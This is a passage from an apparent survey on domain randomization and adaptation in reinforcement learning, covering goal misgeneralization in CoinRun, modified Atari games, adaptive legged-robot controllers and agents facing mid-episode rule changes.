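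The obstacles varied widely across the 100,000 CoinRun levels, but the coin was always at the end of the level. More levels of the same kind would probably not have helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced the misses further.

Varying the coin's position in just 2% of levels was enough to change the agent's behavior substantially, even though the penalty for ignoring the coin was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it 59% of the time, it loses 41% of the reward in those levels, or about 0.8% of its total reward. The harder part is knowing in advance that the coin's position is the feature to vary.

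The new positions need not cover the whole level either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

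Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyze how rare the revealing levels can be before training may miss them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal leads to worse behavior than the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that if

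$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can meet this standard. With revealing levels in 2% of training, a shortfall of 0.02 is enough to allow it. The theorem shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely, and it is consistent with the improvement in CoinRun at 2%.

One recommendation is to minimize the largest regret over all levels instead of maximizing the average return. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep producing them until the agent learns to collect the coin. If the policy can see everything relevant about the level and its worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, agents trained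 with domain randomization learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, but they sometimes failed too.

This remedy removes the need to know which levels are revealing, but it still requires a generator that can produce those levels and a reward that is correct on them.

### Easier games, lower scores

A moved coin might make a level harder. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, researchers have tested agents on games made easier. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that modifies Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one modification stops all the cars.

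Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used an expanded version of the tool to compare agents with people on 15 games, each with one modification. About 130 people each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the modified version for another 15. Human scores rose from the original to the modified version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the modification added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

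The agents' scores fell sharply on most of the games. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the others, was the most robust deep agent, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Across a larger set of modifications, its average score stayed above that of expert human players because it had started so far above their level.

A trained agent can fail at an easier version of its game. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to work out where the ball is. If the game is modified so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the opponent should be easier to beat, but the agent loses the cue it relies on.

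The people and agents were not compared on equal terms. The researchers chose modifications that made most agents do worse and that they expected people to handle, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the modified game, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. Most importantly, each agent had trained on only one version of its game, so the study shows what can go wrong without variation but does not test whether variation would have helped.

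The 2024 paper partly answers this question. Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO agents on the original games and others directly on the modified ones.

| Game and modification | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on modified | Trained and tested on modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after each return | 16 | −13 | 18 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 91 | 2 | 82 |
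| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31 | 20 | 29 |
| Freeway, all cars one color | 31 | 25 | 33 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first seven rows, agents trained on the modified game scored about as well as agents normally do on the original, or better, so the same kind of agent could learn to play these versions. But separate agents were trained on the original and modified games, so the table doesn't show that one policy could learn both versions, or that learning two would help with a third.

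The last two rows show that adding a variant to training doesn't help if the agent never finds the reward in it. Kangaroo and Donkey Kong without hazards are easy for people, who walk to the end of the level. The agents never discovered the reward for doing so, and scored zero even after training on the easier versions.

Designers can also protect an agent from a change by withholding the feature that changes. In the 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image. Color changes hardly affected these agents, because their decisions no longer depended on color. One type, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large losses for agents of this kind.

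Recent agents are still fragile in this way. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained only on the unmodified games scored lower on most modifications, including simplifications. The researchers suggest randomizing the modifications during training. This would now be fairly quick to try, since an agent can practice for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Researchers could train agents on some modifications and test them on others to find out whether practice with stopped cars and lazy opponents prepares an agent for a different kind of change.

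A model that starts with broad knowledge may need less variation. *Odysseus* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that processes both images and text on five levels of the video game Super Mario Land. The paper reports clear signs of improvement on the game's other five levels and on all 32 levels of a different game, Super Mario Bros., which has different visuals and level designs. But such a model has usually already learned from a vast amount of text and images, which may well have included both games. The five levels are then only a small part of its training, so it is hard to say what lies outside its trained range.

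## Does randomized training do as well as adapting during use?

Randomized training alone usually does worse. In most direct comparisons where both policies train on the same variants, a policy that identifies which variant it is in beats one that has to use the same response in all of them. But nearly all the adaptive policies also trained on randomized variants, so these experiments mostly measure what adaptation adds to randomization. In some tasks adaptation adds nothing, because the robot learns about its situation too late to act on it.

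### Estimating the variant from half a second of movement

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, the A1, which walked without a camera. When the robot commands a joint to move, the actual movement differs from the command in a way that depends on the load, the ground and the motors. A short record of commands and movements therefore contains evidence about all three. Training takes place in simulation, in two stages:

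1. A policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning while it receives the true settings of each variant. These are 17 numbers for the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground nearby. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers. The encoder trains together with the policy, so the eight numbers come to represent whatever in the variant should change the robot's behavior.
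2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator supplies the correct answers. In this stage the robot walks using the module's own estimates, so the training data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause.

On the real robot, the true settings are unknown, so the policy uses the module's estimate, which is updated ten times a second. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

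Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation with settings drawn from slightly wider ranges than in training. The heaviest payload, for example, was 7 kilograms instead of 6. The settings also changed at random during each run, about once a second.

| Policy | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Told the true settings | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Randomization only | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
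| Estimates the physical settings directly | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, module switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Searches for the eight numbers by trial and error | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

Rapid Motor Adaptation gained about four fifths of what a policy could gain from knowing the true settings. With its adaptation module off, the policy did worse than the one trained without an estimate of the settings, presumably because it had learned to rely on the estimate. The trial-and-error search needed 40,000 steps of experience, almost seven minutes of walking, so it was unlikely to do well in a test where the settings changed every second.

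The policy trained only with randomization received just the current state and the previous action, so it had almost no memory. The comparison therefore doesn't show that two-stage training is better than giving a randomized policy a longer history. Kumar and colleagues report that a single policy given the history directly performed poorly and walked unnaturally, but the recurrent puck-pushing policy had worked well with one-stage training. Rapid Motor Adaptation also doesn't always beat a policy without memory, as the Nürburgring results showed.

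Kumar and colleagues did not test the randomization-only policy on the real robot, to avoid damaging the hardware, but they did compare their full method with and without its adaptation module. With the module on, the robot could carry 12 kilograms, which equals its own weight and is twice the heaviest load in training. With the module off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but failed to move forward. The full method also crossed sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had contained no stairs, plants or sinking ground.

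### A heavy load and a slippery floor

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) compared five ways to prepare a robot for a specific change. The robot, a two-legged TRON 1, weighs about 19 kilograms and stands on pointed feet, which makes it sensitive to changes in weight and grip. It had to walk either with 15 extra kilograms on its torso or on slippery ground.

One policy trained on narrow ranges that included neither test condition, with payloads up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. A second trained on wide ranges that included both, with payloads up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5. A third used Rapid Motor Adaptation on the wide ranges. For a fourth, the researchers recorded the robot under the new condition, found the simulated mass and friction that best reproduced the recordings, and trained with those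 values.

The paper's own method uses the same recordings differently:

1. Train a policy in a randomized simulator. At the same time, train a neural network, the dynamics model, to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions.
2. Run 20 versions of the policy, saved at different points in training, under the new condition, and record about 30 minutes of data.
3. Train the dynamics model further on these recordings.
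4. Retrain the policy inside the dynamics model, in imagined runs of two seconds each. A penalty discourages the policy from entering situations where the model's predictions are uncertain.

The researchers then tested all five policies in a second simulator, where slippery ground had a friction coefficient of 0.25. Each test lasted 1,000 seconds, with a new walking command every 10 seconds. They measured the share of these 100 segments that the robot completed without failing. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the error in the robot's speed is in meters per second.

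| Policy | Success with load | Speed error with load | Success on slippery ground | Speed error on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 1.29 | 54% | 0.52 |
| Wide ranges | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Wide ranges, Rapid Motor Adaptation | 70% | 0.44 | 95% | 0.28 |
| Fitted mass and friction | 96% | 0.32 | 0% | 1.07 |
| Fitted dynamics model | 97% | 0.24 | 99% | 0.27 |

The policy trained on the wide ranges never succeeded, even though those ranges covered both conditions. It had learned to crouch so deeply that it walked on its knees, which kept it stable across the whole range. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because they required upright walking, so the zero success rates depend partly on their definition of success. They also depend on the training reward, which penalized crouching and ground contact by anything but the feet, but evidently not enough. A larger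 penalty, or a range that widened gradually, might have produced a better policy.

Still, the policy with Rapid Motor Adaptation trained on the same ranges and walked upright, so the ranges alone did not force the robot onto its knees. This policy could estimate the load the robot was carrying, so it probably had less need for a posture that works for every load. Its 70% is rough, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between training runs. On slippery ground, it came close to the retrained policy in success and speed without any data from the new condition.

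Fitting named parameters worked for the load but failed on the slippery ground, where the procedure estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 instead of 0.25. A policy trained for the estimated value did worse than the narrow-range policy, which had trained on friction as low as 0.4. As in the motor example, a controller that relies on a wrong estimate can do worse than one that uses no estimate.

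The researchers tested the narrow-range policy on the real robot before and after retraining, with five trials under each condition. It failed every trial before retraining. Afterward, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oil-coated plastic sheet. They did not test the wide-range policy or Rapid Motor Adaptation on the robot, so the ranking of all five policies is based on simulation.

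### Many bodies and a long memory

Rapid Motor Adaptation uses the last half second of history to adapt. A policy trained on a much wider set of variants may need more evidence to tell them apart. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy to walk with about 100,000 generated robot bodies, including two-legged and four-legged robots with and without wheels. The generator varied the joints and their order, and the training also varied mass, balance and motor control over much wider ranges than usual.

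The policy is a transformer that can use up to about 18 seconds of history. It is not given any information about what kind of body it controls. Its memory, like AdA's, lasts from one trial to the next, so the policy can learn from a fall.

Liu and colleagues tested it in simulation on models of ten commercial and research robots that were not in its training set, with 1,000 randomized environments for each robot. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot got toward a goal. The last column is for the TRON 1, which has no ankle joints.

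| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Transformer told the robot's structure, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network with LocoFormer's training | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The recurrent network's low score shows that very broad randomization is not enough by itself, even for a network with some memory. The short-memory transformer was given the robot's structure but could use only the last 64 steps, a little over a second at the usual 50 steps a second. It did worse than LocoFormer, which had to infer the structure. A longer history can reveal things that a description of the body leaves out, such as how the robot responds to its motors on rough ground.

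Some of the ten robots differed from anything the generator could make. The Berkeley Humanoid, for example, has two tilted joints in its hip, while the generated two-legged robots had at most one. LocoFormer still scored 0.98 on it without practice. In another test, Liu and colleagues doubled the randomization used in training. All four body types then stayed on their feet longer when the policy first had time to adapt.

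The policy also controlled several real robots. In one demonstration, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell in its first trial and walked stably in its third. In another, the researchers cut off a four-legged robot's lower legs. It only stepped in place at first, then began to swing its thighs more widely and moved forward. The researchers do not give success rates for these demonstrations.

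LocoFormer needs very little time to adapt on a new robot, but its training took about 500 times as much computing as a specialist's. That is a small amount per body, since the training covered 100,000 generated bodies. It would be a very large amount for an owner preparing one robot for one expected change.

### When the evidence comes too late

A walking robot touches the ground many times a second, so it constantly receives evidence about its load and footing, whereas a robot arm pushing an object may touch it only occasionally. In *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a real arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target position and orientation. A small metal weight near the top or bottom shifted the block's center of mass, which affects how it turns when pushed. The randomized policy had trained on a range of centers of mass that included both of those tested.

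| Policy | Successes with weight near top (21 trials) | Successes with weight near bottom (24 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization only | 5 | 19 |
| Estimate from recent history | 3 | 19 |
| Estimate from photographs | 1 | 22 |
| Both estimates combined | 12 | 24 |
| Told the true center of mass | 19 | 23 |

Adapting from history alone brought no improvement. The estimate started near the middle of the training range. The first few pushes relied on it before the arm had gathered useful evidence, and they moved the block into positions that were rare or absent in training. Chen and colleagues' guarantees for policies with memory assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which was hard here.

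A reasonable first guess helped a great deal. Wang and colleagues showed photographs of the block to GPT-5, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and asked it for the center of mass and a margin of uncertainty. They combined this visual estimate $\theta_v$ with the estimate from history $\theta_h$, giving more weight to whichever was less uncertain:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\theta_v/\sigma_v^2 + \theta_h/\sigma_h^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_h^2}$$

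$\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_h$ are the uncertainties of the visual and history estimates. With the weight near the top, the visual estimate was 4.0 centimeters above the block's midpoint, with an uncertainty of 1.4. Suppose the history estimate is 2.0 centimeters, with an uncertainty of 2.8. The visual estimate then counts four times as much, and the combined estimate is 3.6 centimeters. As the arm keeps pushing, $\sigma_h$ falls and the history counts for more. In one recorded run, the combined estimate reached the true value of about 6 centimeters after about 40 seconds.

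In a second task, pushing a hammer, the combined method and the randomized policy both succeeded in all 15 trials, so adaptation had little left to improve. The combined method took 78 seconds on average and the randomized policy took 91, but times varied so much between trials that this difference could be due to chance.

### What adaptation costs

Estimating a variant from recent movement takes little extra effort, because the robot collects the data while it does its job. Methods that change a network's weights need more data. Kumar and colleagues argued that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data might be impractical, since a robot without a suitable policy would keep falling on rough ground and could be badly damaged.

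More recent methods have needed only a few minutes. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEMPO, which uses the critic, a network that learns during training to predict how much future reward an action will bring. Engineers normally discard the critic before deployment. TEMPO keeps it fixed and regularly adjusts the policy toward actions that the critic scores more highly, with extra emphasis on moments it scores poorly, so the robot needs no reward signal during deployment.

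Alfarra and colleagues attached weights to the lower legs of a real four-legged robot, the Go2, and let it adapt with TEMPO for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150. In simulation, TEMPO also improved a policy that already used Rapid Motor Adaptation, and the adapted policies performed as well as the originals when conditions returned to normal. But the policies were trained on flat ground without randomization, so TEMPO may help less after randomized training. The method also requires the critic's value estimates to remain reliable after the change. That is plausible for a heavier leg, but in the room with two keys, the critic would still assign a higher value to fetching the yellow one.

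Other methods collect real-world data, then return to the simulator before the policy is used. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, tied a spring to one leg of a Go2 robot and recorded 64 four-second runs. They adjusted the simulator until the distribution of its joint movements and actions was similar to that of the real robot, then trained the policy further. Before this, the robot ended up 2 meters short when commanded to walk forward 4 meters. Afterward, the error was 18 centimeters. The robot could also walk sideways in a direction where it had previously failed.

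The same approach failed on a humanoid robot called Digit, which fell every time it tried to walk backward. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, and the adjusted simulator didn't reproduce the fall. Policies retrained in it also fell. Dao and Fern conclude that their method needs a policy that already works well enough to produce informative data. A robot that falls immediately may not supply such data, even though one that drifts off course can.

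Dai and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, because the policy they wanted to improve failed in every real trial under the new conditions. They needed half an hour of data from it and its earlier versions, and they name safer data collection as a goal for future work. The data also had to be varied. A dynamics model trained on recordings of a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that in fact collapsed at once. In a simulated test, collecting the same amount of data from 320 policies instead of one raised the retrained policy's score from 0.15 to 0.90.

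Engineers can make learning on the robot safer. *SLowRL* (2026) adds a recovery policy that keeps the robot safe and restricts learning to a small adjustment of the network. This cut training time on jumping and trotting by 46.5% compared with ordinary PPO, with almost no safety violations. *SHOES* (2026) limits which actions a Go2 may try while it learns to walk in shoes. The robot completed 30,000 steps of learning without damage or an emergency stop, and then walked backward faster than it had barefoot with the original policy.

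Further training can also make a policy lose skills it has already learned. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) found that standard methods often caused performance to collapse during training on real robots. They instead used a system that plans with a learned model of its environment, updating only the part that predicts the effects of actions and leaving the parts that evaluate situations fixed. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, their robots improved steadily at inserting a peg, attaching a table leg, and walking over foam and a slippery slope, typically scoring about twice as high as with the alternatives.

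### Adapters that learn from variation

These drawbacks favor preparation, but the two approaches overlap, since most of the successful adapters learned from randomized variants. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2022) tested the effect of randomization by training a robot hand's adaptive policy while keeping the objects' size, mass and friction fixed. This policy did much worse than one trained with randomization, especially on objects outside the training range.

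Methods that learn from new data can also depend on the variety of their earlier training data. When Levy and colleagues cut their simulated training data to a tenth, success at inserting the peg fell from 90% to 6% in simulated tests. When they kept the full amount but used only expert runs, without mistakes and recoveries, success fell to 10%.

Dao and Fern argue that policies with fixed weights can only select the most suitable behavior from the range they trained on, and so work much like ordinary randomization. The evidence partly supports them. When Dai's robot carried the heavy load, Rapid Motor Adaptation followed speed commands less accurately than the retrained policy, although its training range included that load. But such policies don't always fail outside their training range. The A1 carried twice its heaviest training load, and LocoFormer walked on shortened legs.

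Changing a policy's weights makes it less important for the training range to include the new condition. The policy that Dai and colleagues retrained for the real robot had never been trained with more than 3 extra kilograms, but after half an hour of data it could usually walk with 15.

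## What if the change comes in the middle of an episode?

Most domain randomization keeps the variant fixed for a whole episode. According to *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a hidden context that stays fixed for an extended interaction is a convenient common framework for agents that adapt through memory.

When the rules stay fixed within each training episode, a policy with memory can learn to stop checking them. Once the agent has worked out that the yellow key opens the door, it loses no reward by ignoring later evidence. But a real robot's load can shift while it is walking. The robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube failed more often after its physics changed mid-trial than after it lost its memory.

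### How much contrary evidence an agent needs

Suppose the lock in the room with two keys opens 80% of the time for the right key and 20% for the wrong one. The agent starts out treating the two rules as equally likely. Each time the yellow key opens the door, the agent multiplies the odds that yellow is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each time it fails, the agent divides them by 4.

If the agent assumes that the rule never changes, ten successes in a row with the yellow key bring the odds in its favor to $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. If the blue key then becomes the right one, the odds return to even only when failures with the yellow key outnumber new successes by ten. This takes about 17 attempts on average, because the yellow key still opens the door one time in five. The delay grows with experience. After 1,000 attempts under the old rule, the agent typically needs about 1,000 more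 before it favors the blue key.

Now suppose the agent assumes that the right key changes with probability $h$ between attempts. Before each attempt, odds of $o$ to 1 become

$$o' = \frac{(1-h)\,o + h}{h\,o + (1-h)}$$

With $h = 0.01$, these odds can never exceed 99 to 1 before an attempt, however long the yellow key has worked. During a long run of successes, they settle near 74 to 1 before each attempt and rise to 297 to 1 after it. Three failures in a row then bring them just below even.

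The price is more false alarms. Even while yellow remains the right key, it will sometimes fail three times in a row.

| Assumed chance of a switch | Settled odds before an attempt | Failures in a row needed to overturn them | Average wait for such a run if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 749 to 1 | 5 | 3,905 attempts |
| 1% | 74 to 1 | 3 | 155 attempts |
| 10% | 7 to 1 | 2 | 30 attempts |

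With the 1% assumption, a false alarm usually does little harm, since one more result in yellow's favor restores the agent's preference, though it would do more harm if changing keys meant a long walk. By comparison, an agent that rules out switches and has reached odds of a million to one for yellow has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever returning to even odds while yellow stays right.

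The assumed rate doesn't have to be accurate. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% adds only two failures to the number needed. Assuming that switches never happen is much worse, because the delay then has no upper limit.

### Where the assumption comes from

Training can make a neural network behave as if it had a setting for $h$, even though it has no explicit one. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested this with sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence was divided into segments with different probabilities of a one, and the networks had to predict the next digit without being told where the segments began. For two patterns of switching, the researchers could compare the networks with the best possible predictor. The best trained networks came close to it, except that the simplest type of recurrent network had a slightly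 larger error on one pattern. When every segment had the same length, the networks learned to anticipate the switches exactly.

The networks also learned the timing of switches in their training data, and Genewein and colleagues point out that optimal performance is no longer guaranteed when the timing changes. Performance also declined on sequences longer than those in training, though it remained reasonably good. These networks only made predictions, but an agent that acts may also have to try something to find out whether the rule has changed.

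If training never includes a switch in the middle of an episode, it doesn't reward the network for detecting one. With a perfectly reliable lock, no training episode would have the yellow key open the door and later fail to. After such a failure, the agent might fetch the blue key or keep trying the yellow one, depending on how the network happens to generalize.

Including switches in training may not be enough if the learning method is designed for a single variant per episode. In *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022), Chen, Zhu and colleagues examined this problem in VariBAD, a method that summarizes the episode so far as an estimate of the hidden variant. VariBAD trains each estimate to reconstruct the whole episode, including parts that took place under other variants, so the estimate can become an average of them all. Their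 method, SeCBAD, also estimates when the last change happened and uses only the data since then.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a target direction that changed abruptly and without notice. The researchers lengthened the episodes from 100 steps to 500 but kept the average time between changes the same. VariBAD's reward per step fell as the number of changes per episode grew, while SeCBAD's stayed nearly the same. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024) also reports a drastic drop in VariBAD's performance when the hidden context changes within an episode.

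SeCBAD did about as well assuming a fixed 1 in 80 chance of change at each step as it did with a more accurate assumption about the timing of changes. This fits the lock example, where the exact value of $h$ mattered much less than whether it was zero.

### Sudden changes while a robot is walking

Some robotics projects vary the physics within an episode. When Kumar and colleagues trained the four-legged A1 with Rapid Motor Adaptation, they redrew the physical settings with a probability of 0.4% at each step, or about every 2.5 seconds. The method's memory also covers only half a second, so evidence from before a change soon drops out.

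Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, applied the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot that falls more easily. The system could not estimate the physical settings accurately from Cassie's movements, and the walking policy had trained only with accurate ones. Their version, A-RMA, therefore adds a third training stage in which the policy practices with the imperfect estimates. Training episodes lasted up to 83 seconds, with new physical settings every 8 seconds.

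They compared four versions in ten simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds each.

| Policy | Average time before falling |
|---|---|
| A-RMA with its first estimate frozen | 7.1 s |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 11.4 s |
| A-RMA | 14.0 s |
| A-RMA told the true settings | 14.2 s |

Freezing the estimate halved the time before the robot fell, so continual updating mattered. But the frozen version kept its estimate from the first step, when there was hardly any movement to base it on. Some of the drop may come from a poor initial guess rather than a failure to notice later changes. Freezing the estimate after a few seconds would separate these two causes.

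The researchers also looked for the lowest friction at which each policy stayed stable in a second, more accurate simulator. Both adaptive policies stayed stable down to a friction coefficient of 0.2, while a policy trained for robustness without an adaptation module stayed stable only down to 0.3, the lower limit of the training range. This test measures how well the policies work beyond their training range more than how quickly they react. On the real robot, A-RMA kept Cassie balanced when it stepped onto a wet plastic sheet, but the researchers did not test the other policies there.

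A robot can also get a direct signal that something has changed. In August 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, gave a four-legged robot's policy a running measure of the mismatch between its movements and a simple physical model:

1. The model treats the robot's body as if it were bolted in place. It calculates the torque that each joint's movement should require.
2. The program subtracts the torque that the controller commanded. The difference, called the residual, reflects ground contact, extra load and errors in the model. In practice, the program estimates the residual without measuring the joints' acceleration, which is usually too noisy.
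3. The policy receives the estimated residuals along with its usual observations, and learns in training how to respond to them.

If $r$ is the true residual and $\hat r$ the estimate, the estimate follows

$$\frac{d\hat r}{dt} = L\,(r - \hat r)$$

In the simulations, $L$ was 2 per second, so after a sudden, lasting change the estimate covers 90% of the difference in a little over a second. A larger $L$ would make the estimate react faster but also amplify sensor noise. Choosing $L$ therefore involves much the same tradeoff as choosing $h$ for the lock.

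Yang and colleagues compared CARO with three other policies, all trained on flat ground with the same randomization. The randomization varied added mass from −1 to 3 kilograms, friction from 0.1 to 1.25, and motor strength from 80% to 120% of normal. CARO received no special training for sudden disturbances. 100 simulated robots walked forward at a commanded speed of 0.8 meters per second, and after three seconds each robot's torso doubled in mass from 5.6 to 11.2 kilograms. The table gives approximate average errors, in meters per second for speed and radians per second for turning. RL2AC combines a learned policy with a conventional adaptive controller.

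| Policy | Speed error before | Speed error after | Turning error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARO | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| No adaptation | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| RL2AC | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

CARO's main advantage was in holding a straight course. With Rapid Motor Adaptation, the average speed error hardly changed, but the robots slowed down more just after the load appeared, and results varied more from robot to robot.

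The added 5.6 kilograms was also almost twice the largest load in training, so the change was both sudden and unfamiliar. In other tests in the paper, where the load was there from the start, Rapid Motor Adaptation's turning error averaged 0.084 across five terrains and five torso masses, from normal to three times normal. The error was higher after the sudden change, even though that test took place on flat ground, which suggests that the suddenness caused part of the problem.

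With constant loads, CARO succeeded in 87.4% of runs at 2.5 times the normal torso mass, compared with 84.6% for Rapid Motor Adaptation. At three times the normal mass, CARO succeeded in 64.5% and Rapid Motor Adaptation in 36.4%. But on a rough slope, Rapid Motor Adaptation did better, at 74% compared with 65% for CARO.

The researchers also dropped a real robot from a platform 20 centimeters high. It recovered in all three trials with CARO and fell in all three with the non-adaptive policy. But the residual can reveal only changes that affect the forces on the robot's joints. If the yellow key stopped opening a door, the residual would still look normal while the robot carried the key across the room.

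### Rules that change during an episode

In *AbideGym*, Aryan, Liu and Childress (2025) argue that most benchmarks test whether agents generalize from one episode to another, not whether they adapt within one. Their tool changes a grid world while the agent is in it. At first, a key opens a locked door. If the agent stays in one place for too long, the key stops working and the agent has to step on a new orange tile to unlock the door. If the agent stays put even longer, the tool enlarges the grid and moves the agent back to its starting position.

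AbideGym offers a tool, but Aryan and colleagues did not train or test any agents. They say only that the code will be "released soon."

The design also limits what such a test could measure. Because inactivity triggers the change, an agent that walks straight to the key and then to the door will never encounter it. An agent that encounters it may not have used the key yet, so it may have learned nothing in that episode that it would need to revise. The tool provides a variable that records whether the rule has changed. Researchers would have to hide this variable to test whether an agent can detect the change, and even then the orange tile would remain a visible clue.

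*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt with fixed weights, draws a similar distinction. When a clear signal marks a change, success mostly shows that the agent can follow the signal. The survey also describes two opposite failures. In "context inertia," a long history outweighs new evidence, as with the agent that assumes the lock never changes. In "over-forgetting," the agent discards information that becomes useful again when an old rule returns.

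Run and Ding suggest measuring inertia by varying how much experience an agent has before a change while keeping its experience afterward the same. They also recommend testing each memory method on one case where the agent should discard old information and another where it should recover it. An agent that remembers only recent events could do well on the first and badly on the second. Scores on new tasks whose rules stay fixed, like most of those reported for generated levels and rulesets, don't measure the ability to discard or recover old information.

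Language models can also hold on to an old rule. *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026) tested language-model agents in environments whose rules drift. Some changes replaced one factor that affected the outcome with another, while others reversed a factor's effect, so that what used to help now did harm. In 17.7% of episodes, agents identified both replacements but missed the reversal. The opposite happened in 4.1%. The paper suggests that reversals are harder because the agent has to infer a factor's effect both before and after the change, and its earlier knowledge may be harder to revise.

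## Can a list of training variants anticipate rule changes nobody listed?

Many people play board games by house rules, such as removing certain cards from the deck or having special rules for young children. A guest who knows the ordinary game usually adjusts without much trouble. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) uses house rules to explain open-world novelty, and warns that even a small rule change can make a reinforcement learning agent play catastrophically badly.

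Open-world novelty is a change during use that the agent's designers did not specify in advance, so whether a change is novel depends on the agent. Swapping the keys is novel for an agent that trained only with a working yellow key, but not for one whose training included both rules.

### Kinds of change

Balloch and colleagues sort the changes in NovGrid by whether they affect an object or an action, and by how they change the length of the shortest solution. Barrier novelties lengthen that solution, shortcut novelties shorten it, and delta novelties leave its length unchanged.

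| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Actions | The pick-up command works only when given twice | The agent can handle only blue objects instead of only yellow ones | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |

The old behavior still works after a shortcut novelty but fails after most barrier and delta novelties. NovGrid excludes changes to the goal and keeps the agent's set of commands and observation format the same.

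The effect of a rule change can be hard to judge from its appearance. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example from Monopoly, where a player must own every property of a color before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue properties. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, it forms its own color group, and its owner can build there at once. If both turn lime green, nothing important changes. Training with random colors often teaches an agent to ignore color, which would be right in the second case but a serious mistake in the first.

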